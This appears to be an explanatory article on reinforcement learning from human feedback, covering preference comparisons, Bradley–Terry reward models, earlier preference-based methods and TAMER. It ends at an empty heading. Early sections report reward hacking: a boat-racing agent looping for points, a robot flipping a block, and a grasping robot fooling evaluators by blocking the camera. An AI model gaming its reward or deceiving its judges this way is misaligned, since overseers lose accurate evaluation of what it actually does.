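# Learning reward functions from interactive human feedback, and the need for a teacher who can be queried

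## Why an agent would ask a person what to aim for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a group of machine-learning methods in which a computer system learns what to aim for from a person's reactions to its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer first writes a formula that scores behaviour, and the system finds high-scoring behaviour by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the human-feedback methods to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed learning from a person's preferences between behaviours. Researchers worked mostly with simulated robots and games at first, and later with the language models behind chatbots.

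### The parts of a learning problem

Suppose someone wants Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers use as a standard test, to do backflips. The *agent* is the program that drives the robot. Its *environment* is everything the program has to deal with, here a physics simulator that computes how the leg, the floor and gravity interact. At each small time step, the simulator sends the agent an *observation*, a list of numbers such as the height of the torso and the speed of each joint. The agent sends back an *action*, in this case three numbers that set how hard each joint pushes. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, nowadays usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the record of observations and actions from one attempt, and a *segment* is a short stretch of it. A person can watch a segment of Hopper's behaviour as a video clip a second or two long.

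At every step the agent also receives a number, the *reward*, and the function that computes it is the *reward function*. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect over an attempt, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write in essence as

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over many attempts, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less. The simulator supplies the physics and observations but no reward for backflips, so someone has to provide one.

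### Writing the reward by hand

The obvious reward for a backflip is 1 when the robot completes one and 0 otherwise. This matches what the designer wants, but it gives the learning algorithm very little information. An untrained policy moves at random, and if it never lands a flip, every attempt scores zero and the algorithm can't tell which attempts were better. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, experts usually replace this sparse reward with a dense one, which gives rewards at many steps, and they design it by ad hoc trial and error.

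For the backflip there is a record of how that went. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the reward function that its researchers wrote for Hopper, which amounts to this:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × push + 0.05 × backslide)

Backroll is the speed at which the torso turns backwards, height is the height of the torso, and backslide is the speed of backward travel. Push is the sum, over the three joints, of the force on each joint times its speed. The formula has no term for taking off, going round once or landing on the foot. Its designers hoped that rewarding fast backward rotation, with a bonus for height, would produce all three. After two hours' work it did, though they found the result much less elegant than the flip Hopper learned from a person's choices between clips, which took about 900 choices and under an hour. A reward for a backflip can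 therefore be written by hand, even though Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the demonstration, thought it unclear how anyone would engineer one. Writing it takes an expert who knows what each sensor reading measures and is willing to adjust the weights.

An agent can also train smoothly on a reward formula and learn the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and never finished the course. Its score was on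 average 20 percent higher than that of human players. Behaviour that scores high on the given reward but not on what the designer intended is called *reward hacking*.

A designer who notices an agent exploiting a gap in its reward can add a condition, but the new reward may have a gap too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses a robot that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. A fuller reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up, and it is easy to miss one of these conditions. A stronger learning algorithm may also find a loophole that a weaker one never reaches, so a reward that works for one agent can fail for a more capable one.

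*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) formalizes this difficulty by defining two reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total on one while lowering it on the other. If the agent may adopt any policy, including ones that choose at random among actions, then two reward functions that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant. This is a worst case, but the paper also shows that some pairs are not hackable when the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies.

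Since 2023, language models have been able to write reward functions in place of people. *Eureka* (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote reward functions as program code, at about the level of human experts, and an evolutionary search then improved them. This saves people much of the tedious work. But the search needs some way to tell which candidate reward produces better behaviour, and where nobody has a measure of that, a person has to watch the behaviour and judge it.

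### Showing the robot how

A person could also perform the task instead of writing a formula. *Imitation learning* trains an agent on such demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, takes pairs of an observation and the action the demonstrator took, and adjusts the policy to make those actions as probable as possible. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easier to show than to specify. The method is prone to drift, because a small error such as a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers. A policy can therefore fit the recorded data closely and still fail when it acts.

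*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations, then trains a policy on that reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. It can also carry over to situations the demonstrator never met. But many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) give the extreme case in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. If the reward is zero at every step, any demonstration is optimal because every policy earns the same. Every algorithm therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the candidates. Ng and Russell preferred a reward under which the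 demonstrator's policy beats every other policy by a margin.

Whichever way the learner uses the demonstrations, somebody has to be able to give them. For the backflip, that is close to hopeless. A human body is different from Hopper's, and people don't have the skill to steer its three joints by hand through a somersault, many times a second. More generally, Gammelli and colleagues note that a robot may be unable to execute the actions a human demonstrates.

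Imitation also limits how good the learner can get. A cloned policy copies the demonstrator's mistakes along with the skill, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) argue in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance. Brown and colleagues extend this criticism to inverse reinforcement learning, whose usual algorithms look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. If the demonstrator is clumsy, the learned reward favours clumsiness.

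This tendency has exceptions. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that the learner is certain to do better than its demonstrator if, roughly, the demonstrator is bad enough, the error in the learned reward is small enough, and the trained policy visits nearly the same states as an optimal one. Brown and colleagues achieved this in practice by ranking a set of poor demonstrations from worst to best and fitting a reward that agreed with the order. The resulting agents often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. In the robot experiments, the demonstrations came from partly trained agents and the order came from the true score, so these results do not show how well a person would have ranked them, but they do show how much an agent can gain from knowing which of two attempts was better, even when both were bad.

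### Judging what the robot does

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot produce themselves. Someone who could never steer Hopper through a flip can still see whether it has landed one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper notes exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it unless the answer comes with an explanation. It also describes how evaluation leaves credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to an outcome, to the learning algorithm. A demonstrator has to know which movement at which moment leads to a good landing, while a judge only has to look at the landing.

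A judge can also be fooled. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot learning to grasp objects put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators see depth.

People can judge an agent's behaviour in several ways, which *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies. A *rating* gives one piece of behaviour a score, or just a yes or no. A *comparison* picks the better of two segments. A *correction* shows what the agent should have done instead, as when a household robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf and its owner moves the cup to the right one. Comparisons are by far the most common in current work. Christiano and colleagues chose them because people found it much easier to compare consistently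 than to score consistently. Someone who gives a half-finished flip six out of ten today may give an equally good one a different score tomorrow.

### Why a person cannot score every step

Using a person's scores directly as the reward, one for each step, would take far too long. Hopper's backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, a second and a half of behaviour covers 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, so 70 hours is roughly 2.5 to 10 million steps. Their contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of clips, and comparing single moments was hardly faster, because people need time to understand what they are looking at. At three seconds a step, scoring the whole run would take between 2,100 and 8,400 hours, or one to four years of full-time work. The same researchers' runs on Atari video games lasted 50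 million steps. A computer finishes such a run in about a day, but scoring it would take a person more than 41,000 hours, or about twenty working years.

They asked about a small sample instead. In an Atari run with 5,500 comparisons between pairs of 25-step clips, the person sees at most 275,000 steps, about half of one percent of the total. The reinforcement learning algorithm still needs a reward for the other steps, and it gets this from a *reward model*, a second neural network that the researchers train on the person's answers until its scores agree with them. The reward model takes in an observation and an action, or in the Atari games just the last few frames of the screen, and estimates the reward the person has in mind. The policy then trains on these estimates. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The person conveys what to achieve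 through a few hundred or a few thousand answers, and the policy learns how to achieve it over millions of steps of practice.

Kaufmann and colleagues list as a practical strength of these methods that the person need not be present continuously. But the reward model is estimated from a small sample of the person's answers, and the behaviour it has to score changes as the policy learns. In the Hopper task, the first clips show a leg falling over in various ways, so the person's answers about them contain little information about what a clean landing looks like. When, and how often, does the person need to be present?

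## How comparisons become a reward function

In the method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, a person answers questions throughout training, in short sittings and less often as training goes on. The agent keeps training against the latest version of the reward model while the person looks at clips, and the answers gradually change that model.

### Three processes side by side

The algorithm maintains two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, and three processes keep them up to date.

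One process trains the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Unusually, the score for the same behaviour can change during training, because new answers keep altering the reward model. The researchers therefore used policy-gradient methods, which gradually shift the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected and had already worked with changing rewards. For the simulated robots, they also tuned the *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for keeping some randomness in the choice of actions. If the bonus is too small, the policy can settle into behaviour that an early reward model scored highly and stop trying alternatives.

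Meanwhile another process cuts segments out of the policy's recent trajectories and sends them to a person as pairs of video clips, favouring pairs about which the reward model is uncertain. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The contractors received a sentence or two about each task and the instruction to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For the Atari games, they first had to play the game for five minutes. The system throws away the pairs marked "can't tell" and stores the others with two weights, μ₁ and μ₂, which are 1 and 0 if the person prefers the first clip, 0 and 1 if the second, and ½ each for a tie.

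The last process refits the reward model to the stored answers. In the Atari runs, it kept only the latest 3,000 answers and looped over them continuously, so that answers about current behaviour had enough influence on the fit.

The timing of the questions follows a plan. Before policy training starts, the person compares clips of an untrained policy moving at random. These made up a quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks and 500 out of 5,500 on Atari. On Atari the researchers also fitted the reward model to these first answers for 200 passes before letting the policy train, because a policy that starts out on a meaningless reward may learn something bad that it never unlearns. After that they reduced the rate of questions. On the robot tasks, the rate after T frames was proportional to

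2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it had halved after 2 million frames and fallen to a tenth after 18 million. The early answers provide a usable reward model from the start, and the later ones cover behaviour that appears only once the policy has improved.

### From a choice to a probability

A choice between two clips contains no number, but the reward model has to output one for every step. A statistical formula connects the two. Add up the reward model's scores over all the steps of each clip, and call the totals S₁ and S₂. The formula gives the probability P that the person prefers the first clip:

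P = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂)

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. Suppose the scores add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person would choose the first clip about three times in four. P depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 0.5, and a first-clip total that is higher by 3 gives 0.95.

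This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians use to rank things from paired contests. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In its usual form, each competitor has a positive strength π, and competitor i beats competitor j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). A clip's strength is e raised to the clip's total score. Christiano and colleagues explain their reward model by analogy with the Elo ratings of chess players, which are closely related. A gap in predicted reward estimates the chance that a person picks one clip over the other, just as a gap in Elo points estimates the chance that one player beats the other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026),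 which studies how quickly procedures based on Zermelo's find the strengths, lists the alignment of AI systems with human preferences among the model's applications.

One way to derive the formula is to assume that odds multiply. If a person prefers clip A to clip B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at odds of 2 to 1, then they must prefer A to C at odds of 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that this rule, with the assumption that each competitor (here a clip) has a single strength, leads only to the Bradley–Terry model. No reward function can reproduce the preferences of a teacher who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the model has to treat some of their answers as noise. The exact shape of the curve matters less, because the main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the normal distribution and, according to Hamilton and colleagues, usually gives very similar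 results when fitted to the same data.

Christiano and colleagues also added up the scores without discounting, which assumes that the person doesn't care whether the good moment comes at the beginning or the end of a clip. They mention that one could instead estimate how much a person discounts, but the difference is probably small for clips of under two seconds.

### Fitting the reward model to the answers

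At the start the reward model's predictions are worthless. Fitting improves them by reducing a number called the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one answer is

loss = −μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, P is 0.73. If the person does choose the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If they choose the second, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. For a tie it is the average of the two, 0.81, and it would be lowest if the totals were equal. The fitting procedure adds up the losses for all the stored answers and changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers the sum.

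The size of each correction depends on how unexpected the answer was. The derivative of the loss with respect to S₁ − S₂ is P − μ₁. When the person agrees with the prediction, the derivative is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, and fitting widens the gap between the clips a little. When the person disagrees, it is 0.73, nearly three times as large in magnitude, and fitting narrows the gap.

Each answer is about a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward for each step. The formula contains only each clip's total score, so one answer pushes up the scores of all steps in the chosen clip equally and pushes down those in the other clip. The scores of individual steps separate over many answers. In the video game Pong, for example, the ball crosses the middle of the screen both in clips where the agent wins a point and in clips where it loses one. Over hundreds of comparisons, the pushes on these frames largely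 cancel, while frames that appear mostly in the preferred clips end up with high scores.

A single pair of clips can't determine how large the gap between their scores should be, because widening it always lowers the loss. Hamilton and colleagues show that separate strengths can be estimated only if, however the competitors are divided into two groups, someone in the second group has beaten someone in the first. Seven hundred pairs with no clip in common don't come close to meeting this condition. Even if all 1,400 strengths could be estimated, they wouldn't help train the policy, because its next clip would not be among them. The reward model gets around this because it is a single network that scores each step from its content, so what it learns from one clip carries over to similar clips.

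The same flexibility lets a network memorise the answers instead of finding what they have in common. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by penalising large weights and holding back 1/e of the answers, about 37 percent, as a check. They adjusted the penalty so the loss on the held-back answers stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the others. They also trained three networks on different random samples of the answers, normalised each network's scores, and used the average as the reward.

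### Slips of the hand and missing constants

In the plain formula, a large enough gap makes a contrary answer practically impossible. Real people press the wrong key now and then, however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random picks, half of them landing on each clip:

P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05

In the example, the 10 percent assumption only lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71, but it has a much larger effect when the reward model is confident. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower one, the loss under the plain formula is 10, which is enough for one mistake to distort the network. With the 10 percent assumption the loss is 3.0, and it can't go higher however large the gap is.

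Comparisons also leave something undetermined. Add 1 to the reward of every step. A clip of 25 steps then gains 25 points, so the totals of 2 and 1 become 27 and 26, and

e²⁷ / (e²⁷ + e²⁶) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

since the factor e²⁵ cancels. As long as both clips are the same length, no number of answers can distinguish a reward function from the same function plus a constant. The researchers settled the matter by convention and shifted the rewards so that their average was zero.

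Whether the constant affects the policy depends on the task. If every attempt lasts equally long, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it has no effect. If an attempt can end early, a bonus of 1 per step gives the agent a reason to prolong it, and a penalty of 1 gives it a reason to finish quickly. The robot simulators that Christiano and colleagues used originally ended attempts early, for instance when a robot fell over. They removed these endings because an agent could infer something about the goal from them, and they wanted it to learn the goal from the answers alone. In the reward used to check the results, they replaced the early ending with a penalty, which the agent also had to learn about from the answers. For the same reason, they blacked out the score display on the Atari screens.

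The answers do carry information about the scale of the rewards, which reflects how consistently the person chooses. For example, doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the probability of choosing the higher-scored option from 0.73 to 0.88. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so the researchers were free to rescale them. They set the standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, where that value suited the learning algorithm's usual settings.

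### Results on robots and games

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues first chose tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to score the results. Eight of these tasks involved simulated robots, such as making Hopper travel to the right. With 700 answers from people, which took 35 minutes to an hour to give, the agents nearly matched others trained on the true reward, though their progress was less steady and varied more between runs.

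The researchers also ran the method with a synthetic teacher, a program that compares clips by the true reward. Agents trained on people's answers usually did about as well as those trained on the program's answers, or somewhat worse. With 1,400 answers from the program, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, even though the answers contain no information beyond it. The proposed explanation is that the reward model gives credit for whatever usually comes just before a high reward, so the policy gets useful signals sooner. OpenAI described something similar in the games, where the reward model had learned to assign value to oxygen in Seaquest, a submarine game, and to predict upcoming points in Breakout and Pong.

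The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 answers for each game, which took a person about five hours. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers from the synthetic teacher were enough to match or nearly match training on the game's score. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents eventually came close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never caught up. In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent that learned from people's answers never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the joint project, that in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all".

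The opposite happened in Enduro, a car-racing game. An agent that steers at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the game's score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained from their comparisons outscored one trained on the game's score with the same learning algorithm.

The curves for human teachers come from one training run per task, whereas those for the synthetic teacher average three or five runs. One of the researchers answered the queries for two of the eight robots because time was short. On the other tasks, contractors followed fairly exact written rules. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's central joint moved further to the right, with its height as a tiebreaker. These experiments show that a policy can learn a known goal from comparisons, but they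 give less evidence about goals that nobody could write down.

The evidence for this comes from a few demonstrations. Besides the backflip, the researchers trained Half-Cheetah, a flat simulated robot with two legs, to run forward on one leg, using 800 answers and less than an hour. With about 1,300 answers and 4 million frames, they taught an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them. It did so for a substantial part of each run, though changes in the background confused it. These goals have no official score, so the results have to be judged from the videos. The researchers answered all the queries themselves, so the demonstrations don't show what someone who didn't know the algorithm could have taught.

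They also compared this method with training the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip. For the robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varies so widely that predicting them exactly is hard. In Atari, where the learning algorithm uses little more than the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. The researchers chose the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening in the clip.

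### What the answers cost

Christiano and colleagues report that giving about 5,000 answers for one Atari run takes roughly five hours, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing on a rented machine with a single graphics processor cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, they argued that reducing the number of answers further would gain little.

Leike, Martic and Legg, who worked on the same project, thought the method would have to work with fewer than the several hundred to several thousand pairs it needed before it could be used on real-world problems. Both views can be right, because the $36 pays for someone who can judge a two-second clip of a video game after five minutes' practice. When the judge has to be an engineer or a doctor, or has to study each example for ten minutes, labour costs far more than computing. Labour's share of the cost also rises if computing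 gets cheaper while people judge no faster.

The share of an agent's behaviour that a person has to review depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues put it at about 0.1 percent of the agent's interactions in the conference version of their paper and at less than 1 percent in the later version. The Atari runs, at about half a percent, fit only the later figure.

### Earlier preference-based methods

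By 2017, the loop of showing a person behaviour, asking for a preference and updating an estimate of what the person wants had existed for six years. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), one of the field's two independent starting points, was motivated by swarms of small robots. A designer knows what the whole swarm should achieve but can't specify the reward each robot should get or show a robot how to play its part. Large swarms are also hard to simulate accurately, so the method had to learn from few trials.

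The method repeats four steps. The robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones, the program estimates the value of policies from the rankings, and a search based on that estimate finds the next policy to demonstrate. To describe a demonstration, the program sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the fraction of time spent in each. The estimated value of a policy is a weighted sum of these fractions. The program chooses the weights so that, as far as possible, each demonstration scores at least one point more than any that the expert ranked below it.

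In a maze navigation test, Akrour and colleagues' method needed an average of 39 demonstrations to reach the goal. A version that sent every candidate policy to the expert, with no estimate to filter out the poor ones, needed 140. In a task where two robots explored together, the method needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as that version. The expert in these tests was a program, which in the maze preferred whichever robot got closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

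Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, kept the loop but chose the next demonstration by picking the one likely to be most useful given everything the expert might still want. They tested it, again with a program playing the expert, on driving an underpowered car up a hill and on dosing a simulated cancer patient. On both problems it matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings, although inverse reinforcement learning had started with an expert's demonstration.

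The other starting point was the work of Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and their colleagues, who questioned whether rewards should be numbers at all. Their *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) revisited an earlier study of cancer treatment that had assigned a patient's death a reward of −60. Any such figure is arbitrary, and the researchers who chose it admitted that their numbers strongly influenced the results. The 2012 paper replaced the numbers with a rule for comparing two treatments. A treatment the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, the better treatment is the one with no more toxicity and no larger a tumour. If one has less toxicity and the other a smaller tumour, the two are incomparable, and the program learns nothing from that pair. The program estimated which dose to prefer in each situation by simulating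 how treatment would continue after each choice. Across 200 simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than any fixed dose or doses chosen at random.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent two clips as incomparable, because it assigns every clip a number and any two numbers can be compared. Christiano and colleagues let people answer "can't tell", but their system discards those answers, and the reward model still ranks the two clips.

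The short clips come from a third line of work. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) objected that the method of Akrour and colleagues made the expert judge long demonstrations. They showed the expert pairs of snippets instead, mostly ten steps long. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever snippet is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting point, with normally distributed errors. Their program inferred the target policy directly from the answers, without reinforcement learning. With an automated expert supplying the answers, it succeeded on all four small test problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and riding a bicycle. The method requires a simulator that can start from any chosen situation, so that both snippets begin in the same situation.

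*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) models the expert's mistakes. The expert is likely to answer inconsistently at the beginning, when every demonstration is equally bad, and near the end, when they are all good. The program allows for errors when two demonstrations are close in value and rules them out once the gap passes a threshold, which need not be known in advance. The 2017 algorithm makes nearly the opposite assumption, that 10 percent of answers are random however wide the gap.

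### What changed in scaling up

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the 2012 and 2014 methods of Akrour's group, and that its way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. But their tasks were much larger. Earlier experiments had used small discrete tasks and continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom, while their simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom and their Atari agents worked from raw screen images. A weighted sum of features was inadequate for these tasks, so they used a neural network instead, which led them to add the precautions against memorising and the three parallel processes.

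Replacing whole demonstrations with clips kept the person's workload manageable. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as those of Akrour's group but less than ten times as much human time. The clips no longer had to start from the same situation, so the researchers didn't have to reset the simulator, but judging became harder because one clip might open with a robot already falling. The researchers told contractors to ignore how the agent had got where it was and to judge only what happened in the clip. Contractors were to treat an Atari clip that begins after the agent has died as average play.

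Scaling up also changed how the learned reward scores unfamiliar situations. In the 2011 method, a kind of sensor reading that had never occurred in a ranked demonstration had a weight of zero, so seeking it out did not raise a policy's estimated score, and the program needed a separate bonus to make it explore. A neural network instead gives a score to any screen or posture, including ones that nobody has compared, and that score may be far too high. According to Leike, Martic and Legg, this happened when the person stopped answering early in training.

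## What it means for a teacher to be queryable

During training, a program sent Christiano and colleagues' contractors clips to compare, showing what the policy was doing at that stage, and their answers came back in time to change what it did next. Someone watching a robot can press a button whenever its behaviour pleases or annoys them, and someone reading a chatbot's reply can click a thumbs-down and close the window. Both are giving feedback, but the learning system has no way to send either of them a question.

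A teacher is *queryable* if they answer on request, about items the learning system picks, while the policy is still changing, soon enough for the answer to be useful, and always with the same goal. A teacher can meet some of these five conditions and fail others, and each failure causes a different problem. The teacher doesn't have to be human, since the synthetic teachers in the 2017 experiments were programs and met all five conditions.

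### What each failure costs

Metz and colleagues call feedback that a teacher volunteers *proactive* and feedback given in answer to a question *reactive*. When a teacher comments only when they feel like it, the learning system has to interpret their silence. A teacher who could have objected and didn't may have approved, or may not have been paying attention. The comments are also a skewed sample. Metz and colleagues point out that a user who bothers to rate a chatbot's reply probably found it very good or very bad, so the rating means something different from an answer to a direct question.

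Robotics has versions of both arrangements. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot asks a human expert to step in when several copies of its policy disagree about what to do, which suggests an unfamiliar situation, or when its estimated chance of finishing the task is low. In HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over, so they have to keep watching and can react only to trouble that is visible from outside.

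A teacher can also answer on request without the learning system choosing the questions. A worker may go through a fixed list of clips compiled in advance, and the list may leave out the behaviour that the reward model is unsure about. Letting the system choose also has a drawback. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) deals with programs that choose situations and ask an expert for the right action in each, and warns that a human expert would see many of these questions as wasted effort. A program that doesn't yet know how the expert behaves can easily ask about situations the expert would never get into.

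If the teacher leaves before the policy stops changing, nobody can judge the behaviour that the policy develops afterwards. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that having an expert label a single batch of situations saves the expert's time, but the trained policy may then do badly in situations outside the batch. Theorists treat access to the teacher during training as a separate assumption, which *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) calls "a much stronger access to expert" than a fixed set of recordings.

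*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the teacher stops giving feedback. Its agents learned to find the exit of a small maze and to drive a simulated taxi, while a program standing in for the human observer told them whether a move had brought them closer to their destination. After 30 attempts the program stopped commenting. An agent that relied only on the comments stopped improving. One that also received the game's own reward kept improving, but that second signal isn't available for tasks where nobody can write a reward.

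How quickly a teacher must answer depends on how the system connects an answer to the behaviour it is about. In an Atari run, which lasts about a day, the policy takes some 2,000 steps while a contractor judges one pair of clips. This delay does little harm because the answer is attached to those two clips and is used to train the reward model, which scores all later behaviour. But an answer that took a week would arrive after the run had finished.

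The delay does much more harm when a person watches live and presses a button, because a button press doesn't show which action it refers to. In one of their maze experiments, Arakawa and colleagues added the observer's feedback to the game's reward. This sped up learning when the feedback was immediate, but when most of it came one or two steps late, the agent did about as well as with no feedback.

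The last condition is that the goal stays the same. If a teacher first wants the taxi to drive fast and later wants it to drive smoothly, or if two teachers want different things, a reward model fitted to all the answers will be a compromise that nobody asked for. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, list users' ability to change the behaviour they want as an advantage of live training. But once users do so, the system can no longer pool their old answers with their new ones.

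### TAMER: a trainer who is present but never asked

Knox and Stone's method is called TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program uses these signals to fit a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the trainer's feedback for taking action a in situation s. After each signal h, the program computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and adjusts the model slightly to reduce it. When the trainer presses nothing, the program makes no change, since Knox and Stone reason that the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped because they are satisfied.

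The program has to work out which action each key press was about. In Tetris this is easy, because the agent places less than one piece a second. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car with a weak engine must climb a steep hill, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can respond. TAMER therefore spreads the credit for a signal over several recent actions, according to how likely each is to have prompted it. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that people respond between 200 and 600 milliseconds after what they are judging, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The step before it covers 100 of the range's 400 milliseconds, so it gets a quarter of the credit. The two steps before that lie wholly within the range and get three eighths each.

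The agent then acts *greedily*, always taking the action with the highest predicted feedback. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent also weighs the rewards that will follow later. TAMER leaves this out because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later effects. In Mountain Car, for example, the car can't climb the hill directly and has to roll backwards first to gain momentum. A trainer who understands this approves of the backward roll because of what it leads to, so the agent doesn't need to trace a later success back to that action. Acting greedily amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero, so that only the immediate reward counts. Course slides from UT Austin, where Knox and Stone worked, describe this as turning an apparent reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples.

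An agent that tries to collect as much approval as possible over time can learn to repeat a loop of actions that earns approval and never finish the task. The greedy agent has no reason to do this because it ignores later feedback.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback can still try new actions. When the trainer disapproves of an action, the predicted feedback for that action falls until another has the highest prediction, and the agent tries that one instead. This works as long as the trainer knows which actions are good. If the trainer has overlooked a good action, the agent may never try it.

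Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. The best comparable method that Knox and Stone found also adjusted a learned model slightly after each move, and it reached 50 lines after about 120 games. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. In Mountain Car, TAMER beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts, after which a version tuned for longer training was about as good. A live trainer helped most at the beginning, and most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further.

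The trainer in TAMER is present while the policy is changing and responds within a second, so two of the conditions hold. But the program can't query the trainer. If its predictions for some unusual placement of a Tetris piece are poor, it can only wait until that placement occurs in play and the trainer happens to react.

### Deep TAMER

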